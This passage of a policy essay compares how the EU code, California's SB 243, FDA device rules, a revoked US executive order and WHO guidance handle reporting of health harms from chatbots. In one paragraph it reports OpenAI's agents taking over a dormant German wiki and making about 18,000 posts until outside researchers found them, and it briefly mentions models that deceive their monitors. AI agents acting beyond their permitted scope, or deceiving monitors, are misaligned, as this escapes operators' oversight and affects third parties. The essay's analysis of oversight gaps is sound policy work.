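An incident duty also depends on somebody connecting the harm with the model. OpenAI held the analyst's conversations but could not have learned from them that she had died. The EU code tries to address this by having signatories search police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and by asking them to make reporting easy for users and other companies. These measures would probably have brought the case to OpenAI's attention once her family spoke publicly, but the company would not learn of a death that nobody wrote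 about.

An incident unrelated to health shows how much can go unnoticed. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant website for two months and made about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI reported it to the Commission. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. No measurable harm had been shown, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. Bad medical advice is harder to spot because it is spread across private conversations.

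### California's rules for companion chatbots

The law that comes closest to addressing the suicide case has no compute threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, meaning one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, although it was not designed mainly for companionship. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users may have a heightened attachment to it, which would make it hard to argue otherwise.

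An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, creates no right for individuals to sue.

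From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention in the state's Department of Public Health. Few other AI reporting duties require filing with a health agency. The report covers the operator's protocols and the number of crisis referrals its chatbot made in the previous calendar year, and the office will post the data online.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean more users, more distress or better detection, and the law does not require reports to include the number of users, missed cases or deaths. The health policy analyst would appear in the report only if the chatbot had given her a hotline number. Common Sense Media found that the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. That drop would show up as fewer referrals, which a casual reader might take for good news.

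Operators must measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods," but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law offers no guidance on which methods qualify. Companies could therefore publish figures that can't be compared. The state could fix much of this by asking companies for the number of users, the method, and an independently checked sample of conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral.

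### Medical devices and hospital errors

American medical device rules already cover the near misses that the AI laws leave out. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. When urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm, the manufacturer has five working days to report. Under these rules, the manufacturer would have to report the faulty dosing update even if every parent had noticed the mistake.

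Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A company that sells a dose calculator for parents would probably be covered by the FDA's device rules. According to NPR, general chatbots are neither marketed nor regulated as health care technology, so OpenAI would have no duty to tell the FDA if ChatGPT gave a parent the wrong dose. A company can therefore stay outside the rules by avoiding medical claims.

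Section 8 of Biden's order gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up the safety program mentioned in the White House fact sheet, working with patient safety organizations, which collect reports of errors from hospitals and doctors. The program was meant to establish a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI and specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients. The repository could have linked similar errors in different hospitals, but it would have included the man who ate bromide at home only if his hospital had recognized the cause and reported it. Trump revoked the order less than three months after the deadline.

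### Disclosure and audits without an incident

Other proposals would require disclosure before anyone is injured. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards for foundation models, including the precautions they took when answering medical and health questions. The bill would have covered models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, regardless of their training compute. Congress never passed it. The bill's weakness is that a company could have described its precautions accurately without showing whether they worked.

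The WHO's guidance on large multimodal models, which accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images, goes further. It was published in January 2024 as part of *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* and covers use by doctors and by patients investigating their own symptoms. It recommends that governments have an agency assess and approve models intended for health care. For models in large-scale use, it also recommends that independent auditors examine the effects after release and publish results broken down by user characteristics such as age, race or disability. An auditor who samples conversations can find wrong doses that no patient or doctor has traced to a chatbot. However, the guidance is not binding, and approval for intended medical uses would leave the same gap for general chatbots as the device rules do.

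### One health threshold or separate rules

A government could replace these rules with a single test, requiring a report whenever a model is likely to contribute to the death of, or serious harm to, more than a set number of people a year. This would treat a death from bad advice the same as a death from a poisoning. It would also end the disparity in California, where a developer must now report a model that deceives its monitors but need not report that 60 children were poisoned.

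Outbreaks and everyday harms require different estimates. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. That averages 10 deaths a year, the same as a chatbot whose bad advice kills 10 people annually. But nobody can measure the chance of the outbreak. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average is one death or 100, and the model could fall on either side of any threshold between those figures. Deaths from bad advice can be counted in principle, but only after release and with a comparison group.

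Officials also need different kinds of reports for attacks and for everyday harms. A failed poisoning is worth reporting individually and in confidence, to people who can ask which step the model helped with. A single bad reply about a headache medicine is worth little, and tens of thousands of such reports a week would overwhelm a small team of biologists. For everyday harms, health officials need regular public figures that include the number of users and the method.

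The EU comes closest to a single test, since its definition of a serious incident covers harms involving weapons, medicines and suicides. But the code sets different deadlines for different harms, and only providers of models with systemic risk have to report. If a small company's medical chatbot hurt the same 60 children, no one would have to report it unless the chatbot ran on a covered model or another law applied.

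Separate rules for weapons and everyday advice, with a shared definition of serious harm to health, seem better. For weapons, the trigger should include attempts as well as injuries. For everyday advice, it should depend on the number of users and, like the device rules, include dangerous malfunctions. Companies that must publish their failures will have some reason to look less hard for them, so the figures would be much more reliable if independent auditors chose the sample of conversations.
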